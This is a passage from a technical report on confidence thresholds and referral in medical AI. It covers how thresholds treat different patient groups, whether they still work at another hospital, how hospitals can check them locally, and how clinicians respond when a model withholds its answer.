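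The same caution applies to part of the X-ray result, because Jones and colleagues also defined groups by the correct answer. Accuracy among patients with an effusion is the model's sensitivity, and applying a threshold can lower it even if the model is perfectly calibrated. But a difference between effusion patients with and without a chest tube is still a warning that the model relies on the tube.

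### When the disease itself lowers confidence

Some diseases change a recording enough to make the model less certain, so patients with those diseases receive fewer automatic answers. In *Hypnogram and Hypnodensity Analysis of REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder*, van der Aar, van Gilst and colleagues (2025) compared 36 people with REM sleep behavior disorder to 36 people with mild to moderate sleep apnea, matched by age and sex. They staged each night twice, once with Somnolyzer using EEG, eye movements and chin muscle activity, and once with a network using pulse and movement from a wrist device. Ambiguity in the table is entropy scaled from 0 to 1, with N1 and N2 combined into one stage.

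| | REM sleep behavior disorder | Sleep apnea |
|---|---|---|
| κ with the technician, Somnolyzer | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Median ambiguity in wake, Somnolyzer | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Median ambiguity in REM, Somnolyzer | 0.276 | 0.087 |
| κ with the technician, wrist device | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Median ambiguity in REM, wrist device | 0.426 | 0.270 |

If a clinic kept only REM epochs with an ambiguity of at most 0.276, it would keep half of Somnolyzer's REM epochs in people with the behavior disorder. The reported spread suggests that it would keep roughly 70% in people with apnea. Technicians scored about 12% of the night as REM in both groups, so the difference doesn't come from how much REM the patients had. The threshold would remove more REM from the very patients whose REM the physician most needs to examine. (The researchers pooled epochs from all the patients in a group, so a few unusual people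 could have a large influence on these medians.)

Lower coverage is partly justified here because both models also agreed less with the technician in this group. Whether referral helps depends on why the model is uncertain. Somnolyzer's ambiguity about REM sleep was associated with a loss of the normal muscle slackness, but van der Aar and colleagues could not tell whether experts would also disagree on these epochs or whether the model had seen too few similar patients. More training data would help only in the second case.

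Fine-tuning helped U-Sleep. Strøm and colleagues found no significant differences in median κ between clinical groups after fine-tuning in the two research cohorts, where the REM threshold also worked similarly across groups. At the Danish sleep clinic, however, median κ was 0.75 for people with neither disorder, 0.65 for those with isolated REM sleep behavior disorder, 0.59 for those with Parkinson's disease alone, and 0.64 for those with Parkinson's disease and the behavior disorder. The clinic's patients with neither disorder were younger and had fewer breathing interruptions, so disease may not account for the whole gap.

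Low confidence can also be a sign of more severe illness. In *Sleep stage mixing is associated with poor prognosis* (2025), sleep stages were more uncertain in people with Parkinson's disease, especially those who also had REM sleep behavior disorder. Those whose epochs looked like a mixture of wake and deep sleep had worse movement and cognitive scores, and their movement symptoms progressed faster. A study that discards low-confidence nights could therefore lose some of its sickest participants.

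Small groups can lose coverage even without such changes in the signal. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that a model trained on few examples of a group will be less certain about it, so a confidence threshold withholds answers most often from the smallest groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes the result as a two-track process, in which some people get an AI-assisted decision and others get a decision from a human alone.

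This doesn't happen everywhere. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark that isn't specific to medicine, withholding uncertain answers clearly reduced errors, but its effect on differences between groups was unpredictable, much like that of withholding answers at random. The accepted cases also mostly resembled the full population. A network may also be confident but wrong about unfamiliar patients, so that coverage for them stays high while accuracy falls. A clinic therefore has to measure coverage and accuracy for each group.

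### A separate threshold for each group

The most direct remedy is to give each group its own threshold. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) treats this as an optimization problem in which the designer sets the coverage for each group and the method minimizes errors on the cases the classifier answers. It also requires positive answers to be equally common in every group, which would be a poor rule for a disease that really is more common in one group.

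The table compares three policies for groups A and B. The results for the second policy are based on the assumption that the extra answers accepted in group B are as accurate as the withheld ones were on average.

| Policy | Coverage, A | Coverage, B | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Patients referred, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 80% | 40% | 97.5% | 50% | 80 |
| Equal coverage | 80% | 80% | 97.5% | about 58% | 40 |
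| Refer everyone in B | 80% | 0% | 97.5% | No automatic answers | 120 |

Equal coverage halves the number of referrals but leaves four in ten automatic answers in group B wrong. Referring all of group B avoids those errors but requires 50% more referrals than the single threshold. A stricter threshold for group B might not help, because the model's confidence in that group is higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

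Separate thresholds also need a lot of labeled data, because showing that a group's error rate is at most 5% takes 59 accepted test patients from that group with no errors. If a group makes up 5% of the clinic's patients and its coverage is 40%, the clinic must label about 148 patients from the group. If it labels patients as they arrive, it must label about 2,950 in total. Errors that cluster by diagnosis would raise these numbers.

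The clinic must also know each patient's group before the model makes a prediction. This is easy for age or sex, but a patient with suspected REM sleep behavior disorder doesn't have a diagnosis yet. No clinic could set a threshold for "patients with an effusion but no chest tube", because finding the effusion is the model's task.

### Training for equal accuracy

Jones and colleagues tried to remove the problem before setting any threshold. They trained the model with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which reduces the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest. Accuracy at full coverage and the margins both became much more similar across groups. The worst group's accuracy rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the rate of the random reference, although small gaps remained for the X-rays and the bird photographs.

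Group DRO needs group labels during training but not when the model is in use, so it can protect patients whose group is unknown. But someone has to identify the group and label enough examples of it before training. Jones and colleagues observed that the groups' margins became similar, but neither equal accuracy nor the training method guarantees this.

Other forms of fairness training may worsen the confidence scores. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (2023) tested several methods on skin lesions, brain tumors and Alzheimer's disease. The methods could narrow performance gaps between groups, but sometimes made the uncertainty estimates worse. After such training, a clinic would need to measure coverage and selective accuracy again for each group.

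Another approach trains a separate model for each group. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), another network sends each case either to one of these models or to a clinician, at a coverage chosen in advance. In a test on skin lesions at 50% coverage, about three in ten of the cases sent to a model went to the one trained for the other group. This did limited harm because each model also performed adequately on the other group.

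### Conformal sets for each group

A standard conformal method's guarantee holds only on average across all patients. Calibrating each group separately makes the guarantee hold within each group, but it leaves fewer calibration patients per group and can produce larger prediction sets. Larger sets mean more referrals if the clinic accepts only cases where the set contains a single answer.

In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called SGCP. The method learns a few typical patterns in how much probability the classifier gives to the correct answer. It describes each patient as a mixture of these patterns and uses the mixture to determine which probabilities are unusual for that patient. For example, a probability of 0.3 for the correct answer might be very unusual for an easy case but common for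 a hard one. SGCP would then drop an answer with that probability from the easy case's set of possible answers but keep it in the hard case's set. The method doesn't require data on patients' race, sex or insurance status.

The researchers compared several methods on hospital records, with a target of 90%. There were three possible answers for how long a patient waited for intensive care. The last column shows the average distance between each group's result and the target.

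| Method | Sets that include the correct answer | Average answers per set | Average distance from 90% across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 90.8% | 1.23 | 27.1 points |
| Protecting one attribute at a time | 94.5% | 1.26 | 8.0 points |
| Protecting every combination of attributes | 96.5% | 2.80 | 19.7 points |
| FaReG, which searches for poorly served groups | 90.2% | 1.17 | 0.5 points |
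| SGCP | 90.1% | 1.11 | 0.8 points |

With one cut-off, the overall result was close to the 90% target, but groups were on average 27 points away from it. Some groups must have fallen well short, because a group can exceed the target by at most 10 points. Protecting every combination of race, sex and insurance status did not solve this, and it made the sets of possible answers almost useless. They averaged 2.80 answers out of three, so at most 10% of patients could have a single-answer set. A clinic that referred everyone else would refer at least 90% of patients. With SGCP's average of 1.11 answers, it would refer about 11% at most, provided no sets were empty.

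FaReG was slightly better than SGCP on these records, but SGCP had the smallest group differences on the other three datasets. On one of those, made up of breast tissue images classified into four types, SGCP reduced the average distance from 15.7 to 6.2 points. Its sets still averaged 2.2 answers, so a pathologist would have to read many of the images.

SGCP also needs labeled cases to train the classifier, learn the patterns and set the cut-off. Its 90% guarantee still applies only to the average over all patients. For any one group, Zhong and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee of 90% minus a term for how poorly the learned patterns fit that group. A clinic needs labeled cases from the group to know how large that term is for its own patients.

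## Whether a threshold still works at another hospital

A hospital that buys a model often gets a threshold with it, chosen on recordings made elsewhere. The new hospital may have different patients, equipment and experts. The table shows how a threshold of 0.8 performs at the hospital where it was set and at three others, with 1,000 invented cases each.

| | Original hospital | Harder patients | More errors at every score | Ranking lost |
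|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.9 or higher | 500 cases, 98% right | 250 cases, 98% right | 500 cases, 92% right | 500 cases, 80% right |
| Confidence 0.8 to 0.9 | 200 cases, 90% right | 150 cases, 90% right | 200 cases, 80% right | 200 cases, 80% right |
| Confidence below 0.8 | 300 cases, 70% right | 600 cases, 70% right | 300 cases, 60% right | 300 cases, 80% right |
| Accuracy without a threshold | 88% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
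| Coverage at 0.8 | 70% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Selective accuracy at 0.8 | 96% | 95% | 89% | 80% |

The model is right on 80% of cases at each of the three new hospitals, so its average accuracy can't show how well the threshold works at each one.

When patients' recordings are harder to classify, the confidence values fall but still correspond to the same accuracy as before. The accepted answers are as accurate as expected, but technicians receive 600 cases instead of 300. The hospital can see this increase without expert labels. Lowering the threshold to bring coverage back to 70% would add 300 answers that are right only about 70% of the time, and selective accuracy would fall to about 84%. Lowering it would be the right response if a new amplifier had reduced every score without making any answer worse. The scores look much the same in both situations, so the hospital needs some labeled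 cases before it lowers the threshold.

When errors become more common at every confidence score, coverage stays at 70%, so nobody notices a change. Testing the model on a labeled sample of local recordings reveals the problem, and raising the threshold can partly correct it. A threshold of 0.9 brings accuracy to 92% but lowers coverage to 50%.

If confidence no longer ranks correct predictions above wrong ones, a labeled sample can reveal the problem but not fix it. If the model is 80% accurate overall, every threshold gives 80% accuracy, and recalibration would turn every score into 0.8. The hospital needs a better confidence score, a model trained further on local cases, or a person to read every recording. To detect this failure, it has to label some withheld cases as well as accepted ones and check whether the model is equally accurate on both.

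### Chest X-rays from Stanford to Boston

For *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (November 2026), Zhang, Lam and colleagues trained two image networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, then tested both on about 1,800 images from MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a Boston hospital. The networks looked for pleural effusion and pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). In the table, AUC is the AUROC for detecting the condition.

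| Network and condition | AUC, Stanford | AUC, Boston | Temperature | Confidence on wrong answers in Boston, before and after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.805 | 0.833, 0.864 |
| ResNet, effusion | 0.932 | 0.855 | 0.746 | 0.721, 0.764 |
| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 0.935 | 0.810 | 0.820 | 0.791, 0.819 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 0.926 | 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.702, 0.741 |

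AUC fell by 7 to 13 points. The researchers also tested temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant. They fitted the constant on Stanford images and used the same constant in Boston. Average confidence on wrong answers rose in all four cases, and the researchers conclude that calibration from one hospital does not transfer safely to another.

That conclusion goes further than the result supports. All four temperatures were below 1, and with two possible answers a temperature below 1 raises the confidence of every answer, right or wrong. At a temperature of 0.746, a confidence of 0.72 becomes 0.78 whether or not the image shows an effusion. Confidence was therefore certain to rise in all four cases, regardless of what the Boston images showed, and it would also have risen for wrong answers at Stanford.

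Temperature scaling doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, but it changes which answers pass a fixed threshold. At a temperature of 0.746, a threshold of 0.9 accepts every answer that had a confidence of at least 0.84 before scaling. This is a sensible correction if the networks were underconfident, as the Stanford images suggested. But if they weren't underconfident in Boston, the threshold now accepts answers that it should have withheld.

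The Stanford images are weak evidence either way, because there were only 202 of them and, at the reported rate of 3.5%, only about seven showed a pneumothorax. The researchers also used the same images to choose the best version of each network, fit the temperatures and measure AUC at Stanford, which probably makes the Stanford figures look too good. The Boston labels came from software that reads radiology reports, so some of the fall in AUC may come from the labels rather than the images.

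The effect of the move is clearer in the calibration error before scaling. For the ResNet, this error rose from 0.100 to 0.181 for effusion but fell from 0.080 to 0.022 for pneumothorax, although some of the 0.080 may be noise from having so few images. A hospital would therefore have to separately check each answer the model can give.

Zhang and colleagues did not withhold any answers, so they did not measure how selective accuracy changed, but they found one way a network could be confidently wrong at a new hospital. They produced heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the DenseNet. The upper right lung had the most influence in 15 of its 18 confident, correct detections of pneumothorax in Boston and in all eight of its confident false alarms. The researchers suggest that many Stanford patients had a pneumothorax there because of a catheter placed on the right side. A network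 that has learned a location instead of a disease will confidently diagnose healthy patients at other hospitals, and a confidence threshold will not withhold those errors.

### When confidence stops finding the errors

Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer detector on tissue slides from another hospital system, using a collection called Camelyon17. The detector had a milder form of the ranking failure in the invented example. Withholding the slides it was uncertain about no longer left mostly easy ones. This result covers only one model and one move between hospital systems.

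*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, July 2026) reports a much worse failure. RETFound is a large network trained on retinal photographs. Mardhani left it unchanged and trained only a small final layer to decide whether a patient needed a referral for diabetic retinopathy. One version of that layer, based on a method called SNGP, is meant to become less certain as a photograph gets less like the training data, which should make it well suited to use at another hospital.

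Mardhani trained the SNGP layer on a collection called APTOS, then applied it unchanged to a larger one called DDR. A second type of layer was trained on DDR itself. This layer was Bayesian, which means it uses a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Each test withheld the most uncertain fifth of the photographs.

| Final layer and uncertainty score | Missed patients, no threshold | Missed patients at 80% coverage | Share of misses withheld |
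|---|---|---|---|
| SNGP, tested on APTOS (entropy) | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| SNGP, moved to DDR (entropy) | 616 | 519 | 16% |
| SNGP, moved to DDR (variance) | 616 | 478 | 22% |
| Bayesian, trained on DDR (entropy) | 129 | 72 | 44% |

Withholding a fifth of the photographs at random would catch about 20% of the misses. On DDR, withholding the same share by the SNGP layer's entropy caught slightly fewer, and using its variance caught barely more. The layer classified most DDR patients as healthy, including 73% of those who needed a referral, often with high confidence. Using entropy did withhold more than half of the false alarms, so a hospital that counted only false alarms would have thought the threshold was working.

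Recalibration could not have fixed the SNGP layer. Mardhani tried many cut-offs for calling a patient sick, and the one that found 99% of the sick patients also called 98% of the healthy ones sick. A plain final layer trained on DDR reached an AUC of 0.87 from the same RETFound output, compared with 0.58 for the SNGP layer, so the photographs were usable.

Only the SNGP layer was transferred to a new dataset, so the table does not show that the Bayesian method is better. The Bayesian layer was trained on 8,765 labeled DDR photographs and might also have failed if it had been trained on APTOS instead. The study does support local training as a way to restore a lost ranking, but that training used far more labeled photographs than the small sample needed to adjust a threshold.

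### Thresholds that survived a move

Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022) reported an early and encouraging test in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*. Their networks distinguished between tissue slides of two common lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. They ran each small piece of a slide through the network 30 times with dropout and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. They objected that earlier researchers had chosen thresholds after seeing how uncertainty was distributed in the test data, which a hospital can't do in advance. They therefore set their threshold using only the training slides and applied it unchanged to slides from other places and other organs.

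| Test slides | Accuracy, all answers | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancers, several institutions | 85.3% | 66–100%, depending on training set size | 97.5% |
| Lung cancers, Mayo Clinic | 94.1% | 71–95%, depending on training set size | 100% |
| Squamous cell cancers of other organs | 98.6% | 66% | 99.8% |
| Adenocarcinomas of other organs | 76.3% | 59% | 95.2% |

In tests, coverage averaged about 82% on slides from the original collection but dropped to around 60% on cancers of other organs, while the accepted answers stayed accurate. The pattern was similar at the hospital with harder patients. This is the best way for an unadjusted threshold to fail, because the additional rejected cases go to a person.

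The researchers then tested the network on 4,015 tumors that were neither type of cancer, so neither of its two answers could be right. The threshold withheld the answer for 78.5% of them, but the other 862 got a confident wrong answer. Even a threshold that still works at another hospital therefore needs a separate check for cases that fit none of the model's possible answers.

A change in the patients can also matter more than a change of hospital. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, trained networks to find breast cancer in lymph nodes on Dutch slides and tested them on Swedish ones. AUC fell only slightly, from 0.975 to 0.968. Within the Swedish slides, it was 0.982 for the most common type of breast cancer but 0.899 for lobular cancer, which makes up about a tenth of cases.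 A hospital that sees more lobular cancer could get worse results from this model even if its slides looked like the Dutch ones.

Tests of NeoNaid, a tool that reads the EEG of newborns, show what happens to the share of data withheld at another hospital. Hermans, Dereymaeker and colleagues developed it in Leuven, Belgium, and tested it on new infants there and in Oxford, where the amplifiers and electrode positions were different (*Toward automated neonatal EEG analysis*, 2026). The tool estimates how mature the infant's brain is and marks periods of quiet sleep. It rejects a 30-second epoch if over half of it is noise, if most channels look unlike the training data, or if the network is uncertain.

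| | Leuven | Oxford |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs rejected for brain age, median recording | 21.5% | 16.1% |
| Epochs rejected for sleep, median recording | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Flagged as noise (brain age) | 22.9% | 19.6% |
| Flagged as unlike the training data (brain age) | 1.1% | 2.4% |
| Flagged as uncertain (brain age) | 3.3% | 7.2% |
| Flagged as uncertain (sleep) | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| κ for quiet sleep, median recording | 0.89 | 0.87 |

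Hermans and colleagues conclude that data quality was comparable and that the tool kept its performance. The overall figures support both conclusions, but those figures mostly reflect noise in the recordings, which has little to do with the network's confidence. Uncertainty flags for brain age more than doubled in Oxford, while those for sleep halved. The developers had set the main uncertainty cut-off to flag the lowest 1% of a calibration set, yet for brain age it flagged 3.3% even in Leuven. A hospital that tracked only total rejections would have seen them fall in Oxford and missed the drift in confidence, so hospitals should count rejections separately for each reason.

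Rejecting epochs also did little for average accuracy at either hospital. It mainly prevented extreme errors in estimates from short recordings. One Oxford recording still had a κ of zero, because noise during 15 minutes of quiet sleep led the tool to score that sleep as wake. A simpler explanation for why the tool worked well at both hospitals may be that its software converts every recording to the same electrode pairs, frequency range and sampling rate before the network processes it.

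Certified thresholds can be conservative enough to meet their error limit on data from other sources. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks a language model's summaries of medical documents by flagging source sentences that are probably important and missing from the summary. They chose its thresholds so that, with 95% confidence, the average share of omissions it fails to flag is at most 15%. They calibrated the system on each of five document collections and applied each set of thresholds to the other four. The share stayed within the limit in 19 of the 20 transfers and was 15.5% in the other.

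No mathematical guarantee covers moving a threshold to a different collection. The thresholds still worked after the move because they were cautious to begin with. On the collections used to set them, the average share of missed omissions was only 2% to 10%, so it could rise a good deal before reaching 15%. This caution gives clinicians more to read. On three of the five collections, the system flagged 62% to 72% of all source sentences even when the threshold had not been moved, and Bedi and colleagues warn that transferred thresholds are inefficient as well.

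The collections also differed in type, from conversations between doctors and patients to radiology reports and scientific articles. Moving between them is in some ways a larger change than most moves between hospitals, but it doesn't test a threshold on the same kind of document at two hospitals. The 19 successes were only for omissions. For unsupported statements in the summaries, thresholds set on short discharge records exceeded their 15% limit when applied to long ones, reaching 17.5%.

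### A new hospital or a new scorer

In the Bern study of sleep recordings, a threshold of about 0.75 on the second network's confidence brought agreement to around 0.90 in all three test sets. Bechny and colleagues call two of these sets "out-of-domain", but all the recordings came from the same clinic, and the sets differed in which physician scored them. This shows that one threshold can work for several physicians in one clinic, but not how well it would work with another clinic's patients and amplifiers.

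In NeoNaid's sleep test, an expert from Leuven scored the Oxford recordings, so the hospital changed but the scoring tradition probably did not. Both changed when U-Sleep was tested at the Danish sleep clinic. The threshold for REM still helped there, although κ was much lower.

A new scorer does not change the model's confidence, so coverage stays the same even though the scorer may agree with a smaller share of the accepted answers. New equipment or new patients will often shift the confidence values, which gives the hospital a chance to notice the change.

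In a small test by Bedi and colleagues, whether the system met its limit depended on which clinician judged the summaries. They kept the thresholds fixed and had two clinicians decide what summaries of the same 15 doctor–patient conversations had left out. The system failed to flag an average of 6.7% of the omissions one clinician identified and 21.0% of those the other identified, against a limit of 15%. Both figures are rough because there were so few documents.

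A hospital can tell the two causes apart by asking someone from the model's original hospital to score a sample of its overnight recordings. If the model agrees with that person but not with the local technician, the two hospitals follow different scoring conventions. The local physician can then accept the model's convention or have the developer train the model further on local scoring. If the model disagrees with both, the recordings or the patients are the more likely cause.

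### Setting and checking the threshold locally

The safest start is a silent trial, in which the model runs in the background while staff read every case as before, without seeing its answers. Their usual readings, which the model can't influence, give the hospital labels for both accepted and withheld cases. The hospital can compare coverage with the developer's figure, check that accepted answers are more accurate than withheld ones, and then choose a threshold using some of the patients and test it on the rest.

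A lower error limit requires a larger trial. Bedi and colleagues need at least 19 local documents to recalibrate for their 15% limit, and their system flagged fewer sentences unnecessarily when it had more documents. A 5% limit requires the 59 error-free cases calculated earlier. A hospital may need years to collect that many cases of a rare disease or from a small patient group, and it can keep reading those cases by hand until then.

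Once the threshold is in use, the hospital can track coverage without labelling any more recordings. Suppose it receives 200 recordings a week and expects a coverage of 70%. With only chance variation, coverage will fall between about 64% and 76% in most weeks. If it drops to 55%, staff should look for the cause before changing the threshold. The cause might be a new amplifier, a software update or a different mix of referrals.

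Coverage can stay the same while more of the accepted answers are wrong, as at the hospital with more errors at every score. Technicians who review only withheld cases will never see the model's confident errors, so someone has to audit a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the model's answer first. A hospital that audits five cases a week will have audited 60 after 12 weeks. If it investigates whenever the model got seven or more of them wrong, it has about a 3% chance of investigating needlessly when the true error rate is 5%, and about an 82% chance of catching a rise to 15%. It would usually miss a rise to 8%, which would take many more audits to detect.

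FDA addresses these matters mainly through the companies that make the devices. According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency's guidance on AI-enabled devices encourages developers to validate performance across representative populations, deal with bias early and monitor for drift after sale. The guidance was not yet final in February 2026, when FDA had it on the B-list of its guidance agenda, below the top priorities. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. FDA guidance is not binding, and a developer's validation at other sites can't establish how the threshold performs on a hospital's own patients.

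A hospital may also be unable to change the threshold because the developer has built it into the product. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets developers describe planned changes to an AI device in advance and make them later without a new application for each one. Local recalibration could be one of these changes if the developer specifies how it will be done and tested. Before buying, a hospital should ask whether the developer's plan includes it.

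## What clinicians do when the model withholds its answer

Most estimates of the effect of referral combine a model's answers with opinions that clinicians gave earlier, without knowing about the model. Bechny and colleagues, for example, inserted the physician's original sleep stage wherever confidence fell below the threshold. These estimates assume that clinicians who learn the model has withheld its answer decide exactly as they would without a model. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states.

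### An experiment on respiratory failure

Each clinician worked through nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung condition) often cause it. A patient may have any combination of the three, or none, and each condition has its own standard treatment. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's record to establish the correct diagnoses.

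The clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly divided them into two groups. The first group, of 125 clinicians, saw the model's score from 0 to 100 for every condition. The second group, of 134, saw only some of the scores, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. This group first had to confirm they understood that the message did not hint at whether a condition was present or absent. The model made at least one wrong prediction in three of the six cases.

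The researchers used the correct diagnoses, not a confidence score, to choose which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and enough correct ones that about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. The table covers only the conditions whose predictions they selected for hiding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
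| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |

These figures come from a 2026 revision of the paper. The original version put diagnostic accuracy at 66%, 56% and 64%.

Results on diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, supported the assumption. Clinicians who didn't see the wrong predictions were within one percentage point of their accuracy without AI. But they made different kinds of errors. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18%, and missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a relative increase of 35%. Only the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

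Withholding the model's wrong predictions prevented unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when the model wrongly rated a condition unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

### Possible explanations

Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't. This would have made them more inclined to answer "no", which would explain why false diagnoses fell by 7 points and missed diagnoses rose by 7. It explains less well why unneeded treatments didn't fall.

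The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the conditions they covered and away from the others. Jabbour and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment on a wildlife conservation task in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none of it. Withholding the output did reduce the harm from wrong answers in that experiment. A sleep program that leaves single epochs blank is closer to the respiratory study, while one that refers whole nights is closer to the conservation study.

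A third possible explanation is the order of the cases. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey could have increased missed treatments in both groups. Missed treatments did rise by almost the same amount in both. A group that worked through all nine cases without AI would have shown whether order mattered.

Prior experience with decision-support tools may also matter. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in their practice, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers didn't test this difference for statistical significance. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so familiarity with the tools may not be the reason.

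The 95% intervals for treatment accuracy overlap heavily: 47–75% without AI, 36–65% with predictions shown and 40–69% with them withheld. The differences could still be real, because part of each interval reflects uncertainty about how hard the cases were, which all three settings share. The drop from 62% without AI to 50% with predictions shown was clearly significant, while the drop to 55% with them withheld was not. This doesn't show that withholding predictions is better than showing them all, because each group was tested against the cases without AI and the paper reports no direct test of 55% against 50%.

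### What near-perfect withholding leaves out

A real confidence score would hide many more correct predictions, and clinicians would lose the benefit of them. On conditions the model got right, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI and 81% among clinicians who saw every prediction. Hiding a right prediction therefore lowers accuracy by about 5 points, while hiding a wrong one raises it by about 5 (from 50% to 55%). By this rough estimate, withholding improves treatment decisions only if more than half of the withheld predictions are wrong. For diagnosis, hiding a right prediction lowers accuracy by 6 points and hiding a wrong one raises it by 9, so withholding helps only if more than about 40% are wrong. In the invented night of sleep at the start of this report, the model was wrong on 145 of the 300 withheld epochs, or 48%.

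The estimate assumes that when the model withholds a correct prediction, clinicians do as well as they would without AI. If the message that the model has withheld its answer makes them miss treatments, even more of the withheld predictions would have to be wrong.

Clinicians in the withholding group saw no confident errors, but a real system shows some. Withholding doubtful answers might make people trust the remaining ones more. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested for this effect in 455 online participants making personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI withheld its advice on two randomly chosen decisions out of the first six. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions.

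Among participants who rated their own financial skills highly, 53% of those who had sometimes had advice withheld switched to the recommended option, compared with 38% of those who had always received advice. Among the other participants, 68% of those who had sometimes had advice withheld switched, compared with 73% of those who had always received it, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who always received advice had twice been advised to choose an alternative that could be no better than their own choice, which may have made some of the self-rated experts less receptive.

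All the advice in this experiment was sound, so following it did no harm. If physicians respond as the self-rated experts did, withholding some answers could make a clinical model's confident errors harder to catch.

### Choosing between the model and the clinician

A confidence threshold refers the cases on which the model is least sure, but a person may do no better on them. Sleep epochs that divide experts are one example. Learned deferral addresses this by estimating the clinician's accuracy as well as the model's. In its simplest form, for a case with model score z, the rule is:

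refer the case if P(clinician right | z) > P(model right | z)

The following example uses 1,000 invented cases.

| Model's confidence | Cases | Model right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 600 | 97% | 95% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 80% | 92% |
| Below 0.7 | 200 | 62% | 60% |

Without referrals, the model gets 866 cases right. Referring the 200 least confident cases lowers the total to 862, because the clinician does slightly worse than the model on them. Referring the middle group instead raises the total to 890, with the same amount of work for the clinician.

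The best-known medical version is CoDoC, from Google and DeepMind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version the next year. CoDoC learns from the diagnostic model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis in past cases, without needing access to the scans or the model's internals. Its designers choose how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, and CoDoC finds the range of scores in which the clinician does better than the model by that standard. Because cancers are rare in screening data, it smooths its estimates across neighboring scores, which helped when there were few cases to learn from but made almost no difference when there were many.

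The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC referred only some cases to this process, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, compared with 67.6% and 96.1% for the usual process alone. The average number of human readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the two specificities imply a reduction of about 20%.

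Dvijotham and colleagues also applied CoDoC to five commercial programs that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Specificity improved by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three programs but not for the two best. The researchers then fitted the referral rule to the test answers, which gives an upper limit on what any rule based on these scores could achieve. Even this rule offered almost no improvement for those two programs, which were much more accurate than the radiologists.

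Doctors tend to make more errors on cases where a model is unsure, as Konuk, Welch and colleagues found in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumors from 3,652 patients, and about 14 doctors assessed each examination. The doctors still did better than the model on its least certain cases, so referring some cases to them helped, but referring too many made the combined results worse. The best coverage was 60% with one type of model and 95% with another. The study compared each system at the point where it did best on the test data, so the reported gains are probably somewhat optimistic.

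*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a later system for staging liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, while the model was better at recognizing early scarring. Choosing between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

A rule learned from past opinions can also go out of date. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) simulated a radiologist who becomes less accurate over the working week. A standard method referred chest X-rays to the radiologist at an almost constant rate, while a new method referred fewer as the radiologist's accuracy fell.

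The British and Bangladeshi results depend on the assumption tested in the respiratory study, because CoDoC used opinions from clinicians who never learned that a model had withheld an answer. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as "hypothetical".

### Breast screening in Germany

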